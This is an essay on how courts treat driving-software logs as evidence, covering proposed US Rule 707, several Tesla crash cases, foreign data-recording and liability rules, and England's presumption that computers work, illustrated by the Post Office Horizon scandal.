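The draft note lists matters a judge should normally consider under the rule. Some are familiar from Daubert, such as whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. For the parked truck, that would mean tests at night, on highways, with stationary vehicles on the shoulder. The judge should also ask whether the training data are representative enough for the case.

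Another factor is what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. This could matter a great deal for cars, because a manufacturer might save the "pedestrian" label but delete the camera and laser data behind it. The other side then couldn't rerun the classifier or look at the scene. The deletion may be innocent, since a car has limited storage, but the label is just as hard to check. This factor would give a company that hopes to rely on its software's conclusions a reason to keep the data behind them.

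Under the note, the court should also consider whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it, for example through research licences. An expert who buys the same model of car can drive it past a test dummy, but may not be able to load the old software version or feed in the recorded data from the crash. A manufacturer that refuses such access would have more difficulty getting its log admitted without an expert.

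Finally, the opposing party should receive enough information about how and why the system works. Furman compares this to what a human expert would have to disclose.

Modern driving software learns from examples, and its own engineers often can't explain why it gave an object a particular label. The note says that an inexplicable process should usually fail, but that a party may overcome the problem by showing how the system learned and proving a low error rate. That seems fair, since a classifier can be reliable even if nobody can explain its labels. In Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*, Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, also worried that there might be "no witness who's able to explain how the machine can learn". He was more confident about the need for a rule on this problem than about the need for one on deepfakes.

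The note also warns about "function creep", using a system for something its makers did not intend. Much of a driving log is open to this objection, including drowsiness alerts like those in the Swiss case.

The draft would let a party show the output to the jury without an expert, even when the party needs one to get the evidence admitted. The jurors would then see a label that nobody can cross-examine. In response, the committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machines make errors and that jurors should not assume an output is reliable because a machine produced it. Members had tentatively approved a similar instruction before the hearings began, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025).

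### The objections

Critics disagreed about whether the first draft was too strict or too lenient. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supports the rule's aim but argues that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. This concern is somewhat reasonable, because parties may see a rule that explains how to admit a machine's conclusions without an expert as encouragement to do so.

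Roth answered this criticism in a February 2026 letter to the committee. Law360 reported that she denied the proposal would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert, writing that "the status quo already allows this". The May draft goes further to meet the objection by ordinarily requiring an expert.

Some commenters wanted that requirement in every case, while others thought good validation tests should be enough. A manufacturer can meet the requirement at little expense because its own staff can explain the log, but an injured driver with a modest claim would have to hire someone to explain the manufacturer's software, which could be a serious obstacle. The allowance for exceptional circumstances might help if independent tests of the system were already public, but there may be few of those.

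Other critics said the draft was premature or would cause too many side disputes about whether the rule applied, according to LexVisio (2026). Lawyers for Civil Justice is a group that represents corporations and defence lawyers. Before the October meeting, it asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the rule is necessary and how it could stay workable for companies as technology changes.

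The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. With vehicle logs, too, it would probably arise mainly in criminal cases. In a large civil case, both sides hire experts anyway and Rule 702 applies. In an ordinary prosecution, the only witness may be a police officer who plugged in a commercial tool and printed the report. As more of those reports include driver-assistance entries, officers will read out conclusions they can't explain.

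One commenter, quoted in hearing papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, wanted a rule "custom-made for its purpose" because Rule 702's vocabulary describes human experts and fits algorithms badly. But under separate standards, the same "driver override" entry would have to pass one test if an engineer explained it and another if nobody did, and parties would choose the easier one. The committee kept the Rule 702 requirements and put the guidance about machines in the note, which seems better while the technology is changing quickly.

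### Where the proposal stands

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to send the revised rule out for comment. Instead, it planned to have technology experts and lawyers examine the draft at its next meeting. The experts were to help the committee decide whether it needed a rule and how to word one. PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) lists the meeting for October 15 in Boston.

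The committee does not appear to have adopted the draft since then. In autumn 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. It cited the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Quick progress is therefore unlikely, though this is not a formal rejection.

Even if the committee changed its mind, proposed Rule 707 could not take effect before December 1, 2029. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) includes Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not 707, and the next regular chance to publish is August 2027. After six months of comment, the rule would need approval from two committees, the Judicial Conference, and the Supreme Court, and Congress would then have time to block it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed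 FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) also estimates that the process would take more than three years.

Until then, judges have to deal with the gap case by case. A driver's lawyer who sees "driver override" on the other side's exhibit list, with no expert to explain it, can argue that the entry is in effect an expert opinion and ask the judge to apply Rule 702. The lawyer should do so before trial. In *State v. Diaz*, a 2017 New Mexico case that Johnston describes, the defendant made no Daubert motion beforehand and only later objected that the EDR data needed an expert. The trial judge let the prosecution add one. On appeal, the defendant challenged the expert's qualifications but not the science, and the court held that the trial judge could assume the recorder was reliable.

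## How much a log proves

Suppose the judge admits the log from the parked-truck crash and lets the manufacturer's engineer testify that the driver took control 4.1 seconds before impact. The jurors may treat the log as close to conclusive or decide it has little bearing on who was at fault.

A log deserves more weight when evidence from outside the car agrees with it. Two of the car's own records may not count as separate evidence, because the event data recorder (EDR) and the driving computer may both take the accelerator position from the same pedal sensor. A faulty sensor would put the same wrong value in both records but wouldn't affect footage from a neighbour's camera.

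Gaps in a log make it weaker evidence, especially if the missing seconds could explain the recorded ones. One EDR report published by NHTSA includes a warning that the data may not capture the whole crash and "should be used in conjunction with other physical evidence". A log's weight also depends on who copied and decoded the file, and whether they gain from a particular reading. Even a complete and accurate log may not answer the legal question, which is the main difficulty in a recent Texas case.

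### The crash in Katy

At about 8:03 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, 44, was delivering for DoorDash. He told police he had been using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that does more than Autopilot. He said he had changed the music on the touch screen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

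Three days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, gave the company's reading of the data in a reply on X to a complaint about media coverage. Tesla did not answer questions from a local television station, according to 6abc's *Tesla says driver overrode autopilot before crashing into Texas home, killing grandmother*. In the post, reproduced in Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), Elluswamy wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, that the car had reached 73 mph, and that the pedal was still down after the crash.

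Tesla has cited its cars' logs in response to crash claims for at least a decade. In 2016, when a driver blamed a Model X for a crash, the company replied that the car's logs showed the accelerator "abruptly increased to 100%" at 6 mph, which it said was consistent with the driver's actions (Fortune, 2016). Such an entry is good evidence that the car's computer received a full-pedal signal. The claim that a foot caused the signal is an inference, though usually a safe one.

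Investigators from the sheriff's office downloaded the Katy car's data with Butler's consent. FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* gives a more detailed sequence from the court records. The software signalled a left turn and the steering wheel began to turn left. Then the accelerator went down, the wheel turned right, and the car headed for the cul-de-sac where Avila lived. The pedal reached 100 percent within six seconds. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) adds that, according to the records, Butler never braked or tried to turn away and the car had no mechanical fault.

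The NTSB's preliminary page *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (July 15, 2026) reports that data recovered from the car indicated an accelerator position of 100 percent and a speed above 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. Security camera footage showed the car going straight through a junction where it should have turned right.

### One reading or three

The NTSB's preliminary page is not enough to support the claim by Covering Katy, a local news site, that the agency had "independently confirmed" Tesla's account. Tesla is a party to the investigation, so its staff may be helping to read the data, and the NTSB has not said who decoded it. Tesla's post, the sheriff's court records and the NTSB's page could all depend on the same file and the same decoding software. The NTSB's involvement still makes Tesla's account somewhat more credible, because its investigators can demand the underlying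 data and look for contradictions, as they did after the Tempe crash.

An expert could check the speed using the security footage, which is independent of Tesla. At 73 mph, a car covers about 107 feet per second. If the camera records 30 frames per second, the car would take about 14 frames to travel between two driveways 50 feet apart. Miscounting by one frame would change the estimate by 5 or 6 mph, so it could still rule out 30 mph.

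The footage can't show why the car sped up, because a foot on the pedal and a software fault applying full power would look the same from across the street. The pedal reading is probably right, since Full Self-Driving had handled Butler's earlier deliveries without trouble and nobody appears to have produced evidence against the reading, but it doesn't have three separate sources behind it.

Some coverage also went beyond the evidence on who was steering. The headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) states that a human was "actually" steering the car. The NTSB has not said who was steering, and its page describes Full Self-Driving as engaged at the time of the crash.

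A driver can override part of a system and leave the rest on. Marquette University Law School Faculty Blog's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) says that in *Benavides* the accelerator overrode Autopilot's cruise control but not its steering. The author isn't certain that Full Self-Driving works the same way, but thinks calling it "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading. The court records show that the wheel turned right after the pedal went down. Either the driver, Butler, or the software could have turned it, and a log of the turning force he applied to the wheel might show which.

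### What the pedal does not show

Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on July 1. In Texas they must prove that he caused the death recklessly, meaning he knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. A pedal reading can't establish that by itself. The log could show full accelerator and no braking whether a driver floored the pedal out of impatience, mistook it for the brake in a panic, or was unconscious and pressed it with the weight of a leg.

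The prosecution therefore needs other evidence about Butler's state of mind. It has hospital tests that found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs. It also has searches made on his phone in May, including "Tesla fsd not aggressive enough". The searches suggest he found the software too slow, which gives him a reason to press the pedal, but they are fairly weak evidence of what he was doing a month later, because plenty of owners must have the same complaint. His failure to brake or steer away, and the pedal still being down after impact, fit unconsciousness at least as well as impatience. Footage from inside the cabin, if the car saved any, might be better evidence of his state of mind than all the pedal data.

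Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and Butler on June 23 in Harris County's 61st District Court, seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages, Covering Katy reported. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) compares their argument to the one that succeeded in *Benavides*. After Butler's arrest, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they would seek the car's "collision snapshot", the kind of data package at the centre of the *Benavides* dispute, and make their own determination. Even if the snapshot confirms every figure Tesla has published, a jury in the civil case could still have to decide whether a reasonably safe car would let a driver using Full Self-Driving accelerate to 73 mph towards a house.

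In mid-July Butler was in jail on a $150,000 bond, and his next court date was set for August 10. Neither the prosecution nor the civil suit appears to have reached a verdict since, and the NTSB does not appear to have announced a probable cause.

### The crash in Spring

The Katy log conflicts with a driver's account, and recorder data from an earlier crash in the same county conflicted with the police account. On the evening of April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, hit a tree and burned. The owner, 59, and his passenger, 69, died. Local police said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, which drew worldwide attention to Autopilot, as Shepardson and Jin describe.

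The fire destroyed the car's main data storage and damaged the module containing the event data recorder, according to the NTSB's preliminary report (2021). The agency's laboratory repaired the recorder with help from the module's manufacturer. According to the findings quoted by Electrek, both front seats were occupied, both belts were buckled, and the driver was pressing the accelerator.

Any one of those readings could have another explanation. Someone can buckle a belt across an empty seat, for example. But other evidence also suggested that the owner was in the driver's seat when the car crashed. His home security video showed him getting into that seat, and the car left the road only about 550 feet later. A car accelerating steadily from rest to 67 mph, the highest speed recorded, would cover that distance in about 11 seconds, leaving very little time to climb out of the seat. The NTSB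 (2021) also reported that an examination found impact damage to the steering wheel.

Investigators also tested a similar car on the road. Fortune (2023) reported that Autopilot's steering would not switch on there because the road had no lane lines, and that the cruise control would not go above 30 mph. The NTSB also said that data showed Autopilot was never used while the man owned the car. A recorder that saves only a few seconds can't show that, so the finding must rest on a longer record, probably Tesla's. The conclusion about this crash doesn't depend on that finding.

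The police may have made an honest mistake. The recorder captured the seats at impact, but the police saw the car after the fire, and an occupant who survived the impact could have moved in between. In *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

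### When the proof is missing

In 2019 Micah Lee's Model 3 veered off a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, a woman and her eight-year-old son, suffered serious injuries. They sued Tesla for $400 million plus punitive damages. The case went to a jury in Riverside, California, in 2023 and was the first US trial over a death blamed on Autopilot.

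Both sides agreed that the front wheels or the steering wheel had turned sharply, by an angle the lawyers gave as 43 degrees, but they disagreed about the cause. No record showed it directly, so each lawyer argued that the other's explanation was physically impossible. The passengers' lawyer, Jonathan Michaels, told jurors that no driver could have turned the wheel that way and that "Autopilot went crazy". Tesla's lawyer answered that the car could steer that far in that time only if Lee or someone else in the car had helped to turn the wheel (Nayak, 2023, *Tesla convinces jury its Autopilot wasn't at fault*).

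Tesla also said there was no evidence that Lee had switched Autopilot on. Daily Journal's *Autopilot was on, but driver's input is unknown, expert says* (2023) reports that an expert at the trial said Autopilot was on, but that the data could not show whether Lee was controlling the wheel during the turn. The passengers therefore had to convince jurors both that Autopilot was on and that the software, not Lee, had made the turn.

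Missing data hurt the plaintiff more than the manufacturer, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A juror who thinks the two explanations are equally likely must find for the manufacturer. The passengers had other evidence, including a 2017 Tesla safety analysis that listed "incorrect steering command" as a defect. Tesla said the document described problems that could arise in theory. The company also pointed out that Lee had been drinking.

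Carrier Management (2023) reported that the jury found no manufacturing defect by nine votes to three. Nine is the fewest that can decide a civil case in California, so one more dissenter would have prevented a verdict for Tesla. The jurors did not have to explain their votes, and the court had asked them only about a manufacturing defect in the steering. Some may have believed that Autopilot was on and still seen no proof of a defect. The lack of proof that Autopilot was on was clearly a large part of Tesla's defence, but it is not known whether that alone decided the case.

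Sometimes the whole log is missing. CBS News' *Family of Dallas man sues Tesla over fatal crash* reports that the family of a Dallas man who died after a Tesla hit him in 2020 wants the car's data to learn whether Autopilot, the collision warning or the emergency braking was working. Their lawyer says someone shipped the car to Russia "and the data went with it" (Hoodline, 2026).

Tesla's servers may not fill such a gap. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla largely receives data only from crashes that fire an airbag or a similar device, and only if the car has a mobile signal and a working antenna. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, so a missing upload is poor evidence that Autopilot was off. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes with alleged Autopilot use and set aside 131 as indeterminate.

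### Off at the moment of impact

A complete and accurate log can still mislead. NHTSA studied 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene ahead an average of eight seconds before impact. An entry reading "Autopilot: off" at impact would be true, even though Autopilot would have been steering for about seven of those eight seconds.

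Some critics suspect that Tesla designed its software to switch off just before impact to avoid blame. But Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Streetsblog (2022) that when a collision is imminent, engineers switch off functions like cruise control so the car stops trying to hold its speed, and leave emergency braking on. That seems right as engineering, but it doesn't excuse a company that tells the public only that the system was off at impact. NHTSA's reporting order avoids this problem by covering crashes in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

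The parked-truck case is harder, because 4.1 seconds is long enough for an alert driver to respond. At 70 mph the car would travel about 420 feet in that time. The manufacturer can fairly argue that a driver who takes over deliberately at that distance becomes responsible for what follows.

The driver's best reply is that he didn't know he had taken over. In its 2024 analysis, NHTSA identified 55 Tesla crashes in which the driver had apparently turned the wheel and cancelled the automatic steering by accident, while the cruise control kept the car moving with nobody steering. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds after the override. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and switched its own steering off if he persisted, whereas other companies' systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it without further action by the driver.

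These figures make an accidental override plausible but don't show that it is likely. NHTSA had already classified all 55 as inadvertent, so the figures can't be used to estimate what share of overrides just before a crash are accidental. They also cover only one company's design. The driver's lawyer would want to know how this car signals that the steering has switched off, and whether the log shows an alert and any response to it in the next four seconds.

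### A worked illustration

An example with invented numbers shows how much a log's value as evidence depends on trust in the file. Suppose that before seeing the log, a juror thinks it equally likely that the driver did or did not press the accelerator. Suppose also that the log records a press 95 percent of the time when the driver pressed it and 1 percent of the time when he didn't.

If half of 20,000 such crashes involved a real press, the log would show a press in 9,500 of that half and in 100 of the other half. So if the log in this case shows a press, the chance that it is right is 9,500 out of 9,600, or about 99 percent.

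That assumes the file faithfully reproduces what the car recorded. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the file supplied to the court shows a press whatever happened. The reason could be innocent, such as a decoding error or a file from another car, or someone may have altered it. Then 500 files in each group of 10,000 show a press regardless, and the log behaves as before in the remaining 9,500:

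| | Files showing a press when there was one | Files showing a press when there was none | Chance that a recorded press is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file is faithful | 9,500 | 100 | About 99% |
| 5% of files show a press regardless | 9,525 | 595 | About 94% |

The chance of error has risen from about 1 percent to about 6 percent, leaving about a 94 percent chance that the log is correct. A perfect pedal sensor would raise that only to about 95 percent, while halving the risk of a bad file would raise it to more than 96 percent. A manufacturer with a good sensor may therefore gain more by letting the other side copy and decode the data for itself than by presenting another accuracy test.

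The result also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence had left only a 1 in 10 chance that the driver pressed the pedal, the same doubtful file would raise it to about 64 percent. Independent evidence can raise the chance further. Suppose a video shows a burst of acceleration that is nine times as likely with a press as without one. Starting from even odds, the doubtful file and the video together would bring the chance to about 99 percent. A second printout of the same file would not change it, because the printout is not independent evidence.

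In a civil case, 94 percent is far more than the plaintiff needs on that point. Courts don't put a number on reasonable doubt, but a 6 percent chance that the driver never touched the pedal should trouble a criminal jury. These percentages concern only whether the pedal went down, so the jury in a case like Butler's would still have to decide why it did.

### Logs that no jury sees

A trial is one of the few times outsiders can question the people who decoded a log, and Tesla has recently avoided two trials. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (July 1, 2026) reported that Tesla had settled a suit over the death of Johna Story, 71. The terms are secret. In 2023, sun glare had blinded drivers on an Arizona highway, and Story got out of her car to direct traffic around an earlier crash when a Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit her.

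The car's data might have shown whether the software detected glare affecting its cameras, and whether and when it warned the driver. NHTSA has found other crashes in which Full Self-Driving did not detect poor camera visibility until immediately before impact. Experts from both sides could have argued before a jury about whether Story's death fitted that pattern.

In September Tesla settled a second case, again confidentially, this one over the death of Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, after the judge had allowed the case to go to a jury. His Model S had hit a fire truck on a California highway in 2023 at about 70 mph. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* says data from the wreck revealed that Autopilot "had been engaged roughly 12 minutes before the crash". That could mean Autopilot ran for the whole 12 minutes, or only that someone switched it on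 then. Tesla said Mendoza Martinez had ignored warnings in the car, and the log might have shown when they came and how he responded.

The settlements are not evidence that the logs were bad for Tesla. After the $243 million judgment in *Benavides*, the company had good reason to avoid juries even in cases it thought it could win, and a family may sensibly prefer a guaranteed payment to years of appeals. But nobody was cross-examined about these logs in public, so the next plaintiff's expert has no such testimony to read. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving, which Story's death helped to prompt, is still open and may make some of the Arizona data public.

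## How other legal systems handle vehicle records

US law largely leaves it to the injured person to find the log, get it decoded and bear the risk that it proves nothing. By contrast, UN, German and Chinese rules require certain cars to record whether a person or the system was driving, and a new EU directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if its maker withholds evidence. English courts have instead presumed that computers work properly, which helped convict hundreds of innocent people.

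### A record of who was driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. They are Level 3 systems because they can ask the driver to resume control. The version that took effect in January 2023 requires every car with such a system to have a "data storage system for automated driving" (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023).

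The storage system adds an entry when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason. If the parked-truck crash had involved a Level 3 car, the record might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 22:14:31 | Request to take over | Unplanned event |
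| 22:14:36 | System off | Override on steering control |
| 22:14:40 | Collision detected | |

These three lines would settle much of the dispute, though not very precisely. The times are in whole seconds, so the gap between the override and the collision could be anywhere from just over three to just under five seconds. At 70 mph, a vehicle travels between about 308 and 513 feet in that time. The regulation also allows each time to be off by up to a second, although errors in a single clock should mostly cancel out.

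The "override" entry is still an inference, but it is more reliable because the regulation requires a threshold that prevents unintentional steering overrides. However, the car does not have to record how hard the driver turned the wheel.

The US standard for ordinary crash recorders, Part 563, does not require them to show whether software was driving. Under Regulation 157, if a car has a recorder that meets the UN standard, an investigator must be able to retrieve the control entries from the 30 seconds before the crash through the same diagnostic port as the crash data. Where privacy law forbids giving the date and time, each entry instead shows how many seconds before the crash it was recorded.

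The data must survive standard crash tests and remain readable without the car's main power supply, and the manufacturer must explain how to retrieve them. These requirements would have been useful to the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, but the regulation does not cover Level 2 systems such as Autopilot, and the United States does not apply it.

A UN working group said the storage system was meant primarily to monitor safety and identify when the automation was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The group accepted that people might also use the data to decide liability. The regulation is still changing, and a further amendment passed unopposed in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2025).

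### Germany's shorter list

Germany's parliament passed section 63a of the Road Traffic Act in 2017, mainly to create legal certainty about automated driving, according to Hoeren's *§ 63a StVG und die Datenverarbeitung bei Kraftfahrzeugen*. The section's current text is in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended in May 2026. It requires a car to save its satellite position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the automated system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault.

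| | US crash recorder (Part 563) | UN Regulation 157 | German section 63a |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | A crash | A change of control, a takeover request, an emergency or a failure | A change of control, a takeover request or a fault |
| Speed and pedals | Yes | No | No |
| Date or time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Location | No | No | Yes |
| How long it lasts | Until a later event replaces it, unless an airbag fired | Until newer entries replace it; a footnote links 2,500 entries to six months' use | Six months, or three years after a crash that causes injury or damage |
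| Who may obtain it | The owner, and others with consent or legal authority | National law decides | Traffic-offence authorities, people with a related legal claim, and researchers if the data are anonymous |

In Germany, someone who needs these data to bring or defend a claim over a crash can get them without suing the manufacturer, because the car's registered keeper must arrange for their release. An injured person also depends less on the log, because German law generally makes the keeper pay for harm the car causes, whoever was driving. The log matters more for deciding whether the driver was at fault and whether the keeper's insurer can recover money from the manufacturer.

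The three-year period is a deadline for deleting the data, and it can end before the time limit for suing does. That limit is usually three years from the end of the year in which the injured person learns of the claim. After a crash in February 2027, the data would be due for deletion in February 2030, but the injured person could sue until the end of that year. The Law Commissions in Britain recommended keeping data from self-driving cars for 39 months, three months longer than the usual time limit for suing there.

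ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, complained in its position paper *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen* (2019) that the law didn't specify where the data would be stored or how people entitled to the data would get it. Deutscher Verkehrssicherheitsrat's *Stellungnahme zur Ausgestaltung des Fahrmodusspeichers nach § 63a StVG* (2021) points out that the transport ministry has been able to set the technical design by regulation since the law passed. The UN regulation partly answers ADAC's complaint by requiring a standard port, but this doesn't help someone whose opponent has the car.

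Section 1g of the Act requires much more for driverless cars. The keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including speed, software status, weather and any commands sent to the car from outside. The duty applies to near-misses and unplanned swerves as well as crashes. People with a claim can ask the keeper for this information too.

### Privacy, cost and pictures

Germany's upper house objected to the original 2017 bill because it lacked clear data-protection rules and left too much of the risk with the driver, according to a document from the Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house. The privacy objection is fairly weak for section 63a, since a few positions and times reveal much less than a continuous location history, and authorities may receive only what they need to establish who was driving. The objection is stronger for section 1g, which lists more data. One submission to the Deutscher Bundestag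 proposed giving those data to a neutral trustee, which would anonymize them before passing them on. A trustee could also prevent a manufacturer from holding the only copy, though someone would have to pay for it.

A list of times and codes takes up very little memory, even with 2,500 entries, so cost is a weak objection to it. Newer rules require more data. China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers cars with automated driving. It requires time-stamped entries about the system's status and a fuller record of the seconds around a collision or a serious risk of one, including the surroundings and the driver's actions. Because it is a technical standard, other Chinese laws largely determine who may obtain the data.

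UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. A correction to the draft, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made it mandatory to record images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. A court could use the images to check the software's labels, but they would also show bystanders who had not consented. By contrast, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a proposal to exclude the car's identity, its location, the date and the time from the data in ordinary crash recorders.

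### When the manufacturer withholds the log

A duty to record doesn't help an injured person if the company withholds the record. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this by changing what the injured person has to prove. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it. Cars already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial software update may count as a new product.

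The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the company doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. This presumption doesn't require proof that the company meant to deprive anyone of evidence, unlike the harshest US penalties for lost data.

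Suppose the parked-truck crash happens in the EU, in a Level 2 car first sold in March 2027. The driver breaks a leg and says the steering assistance switched off without an alert. He has dashcam footage of the car drifting and reports of the same fault from other owners, which a judge might well consider plausible. He asks for the log of the last 30 seconds, and what happens next depends on the manufacturer:

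| The manufacturer's response | The likely result |
|---|---|
| It supplies a raw file full of codes such as "mode 3" | The court can order it to present the data in an accessible and understandable form |
| It has the log but refuses to supply it | The court presumes that the car was defective |
| It never received the log, and the car's own copy burned | There is no presumption for withholding evidence, but the driver can try another route |

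In the last case, the driver can argue that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the court agrees and he shows that a defect was likely, the court must presume one. His footage and the other owners' reports would be important evidence that a defect was likely. Without them, he would probably lose, as he would in the United States.

Even if a court presumes a defect, the driver must still link it to his injury. The directive presumes that link when a product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, but it may be hard to say what is typical when nobody knows exactly what the defect was. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with cabin video showing that an alert appeared. A court can also reduce or refuse the driver's compensation because he was not watching the road. The truck's owner could not use the directive to recover repair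 costs if the truck was used only for business.

The directive's recitals, which explain its aims, treat a lack of legally required logging equipment as a breach of safety requirements, which is another ground for presuming a defect. A manufacturer therefore can't gain an advantage by leaving out a mandatory recorder.

Companies object that disclosure will expose trade secrets and encourage speculative claims. The directive partly addresses both concerns by requiring that the claim be plausible and the disclosure necessary and proportionate, and by letting judges restrict who sees confidential material. Small firms may still find it expensive to search for and explain old data.

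The phrase "at its disposal" is a more serious weakness. If a company said it had never received the data, as Tesla did in *Benavides*, a European judge who believed it would have no reason to presume a defect. The claimant would still need someone like greentheonly to show that the company had the file.

### The presumption that computers work

In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once kept computer records out of criminal trials unless the prosecution showed that the machine had been working properly. The test was often easy to meet. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted the testimony of a store detective who was familiar with the shop's tills.

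The Law Commission considered section 69 burdensome and ineffective, and Parliament repealed it with effect from 2000. Courts then returned to a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. That presumption is sensible for a speedometer or a kitchen clock, but it is much harder on a defendant when the other side controls all the evidence of malfunction.

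The Post Office tracked money in its branches with Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of stealing the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. In a 2007 civil case, a judge found no flaw in Horizon and ordered Lee Castleton to repay about £26,000, plus £321,000 in costs.

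In December 2019, the High Court found that the Post Office's Horizon system contained many bugs capable of causing false shortfalls, and that its original version was "not remotely robust". Fujitsu staff could also alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the system's problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

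The presumption was not the only cause of these convictions, and the Post Office's failure to disclose known faults was probably worse. But the two reinforced each other, because a sub-postmaster needed evidence of a fault to challenge the presumption, and the organisation prosecuting her had that evidence. A driver charged based on a "driver override" entry could face a similar problem if the fault reports were on the manufacturer's servers.

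In January 2025, the UK Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption, in criminal cases, that computers work correctly. The call closed that April and did not itself change the law. The call distinguished evidence that software generates from material that a device merely captures or stores, such as photographs and text messages. Driving logs would be hard to classify this way because one file can contain both kinds.

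The main objection to abolishing the presumption is that it would delay simple cases. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, camera and breath-testing device worked, defendants could demand proof that nobody seriously needs. Bringing back section 69 would not help much if a witness like the store detective could satisfy it. A better reform might be to make the party relying on a system disclose its known bugs, error reports and recent changes, and require fuller proof only if these give reason for doubt. For a car, that would mean disclosing any reports that the override detector had misfired. Most companies that maintain safety-critical software should already have such records.

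### Britain's rules for self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives British regulators more access to data than it directly gives injured people. Regulators can require the companies responsible for self-driving cars to collect and share information, and can demand more after an incident. A company commits a crime if it gives regulators false or misleading safety information or withholds information they require, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Prosecutors could have used such an offence against a company that behaved as Cruise did. The Act also creates inspectors who, like the NTSB, look for the causes of incidents rather than assign blame.

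Much of the detail of Britain's system depends on later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. For cars approved under Regulation 157, Britain's approval agency, the Vehicle Certification Agency, already checks that the manufacturer has explained how to download the stored data and how long the car will keep them, according to its *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

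### Who chooses the expert

Lawyers eventually exposed Horizon's faults in an adversarial trial, the kind used in the US. But the case took 555 claimants and outside funding, and legal and funding costs took up most of the £57.75 million settlement. A single driver disputing a log entry could not bring a case on that scale.

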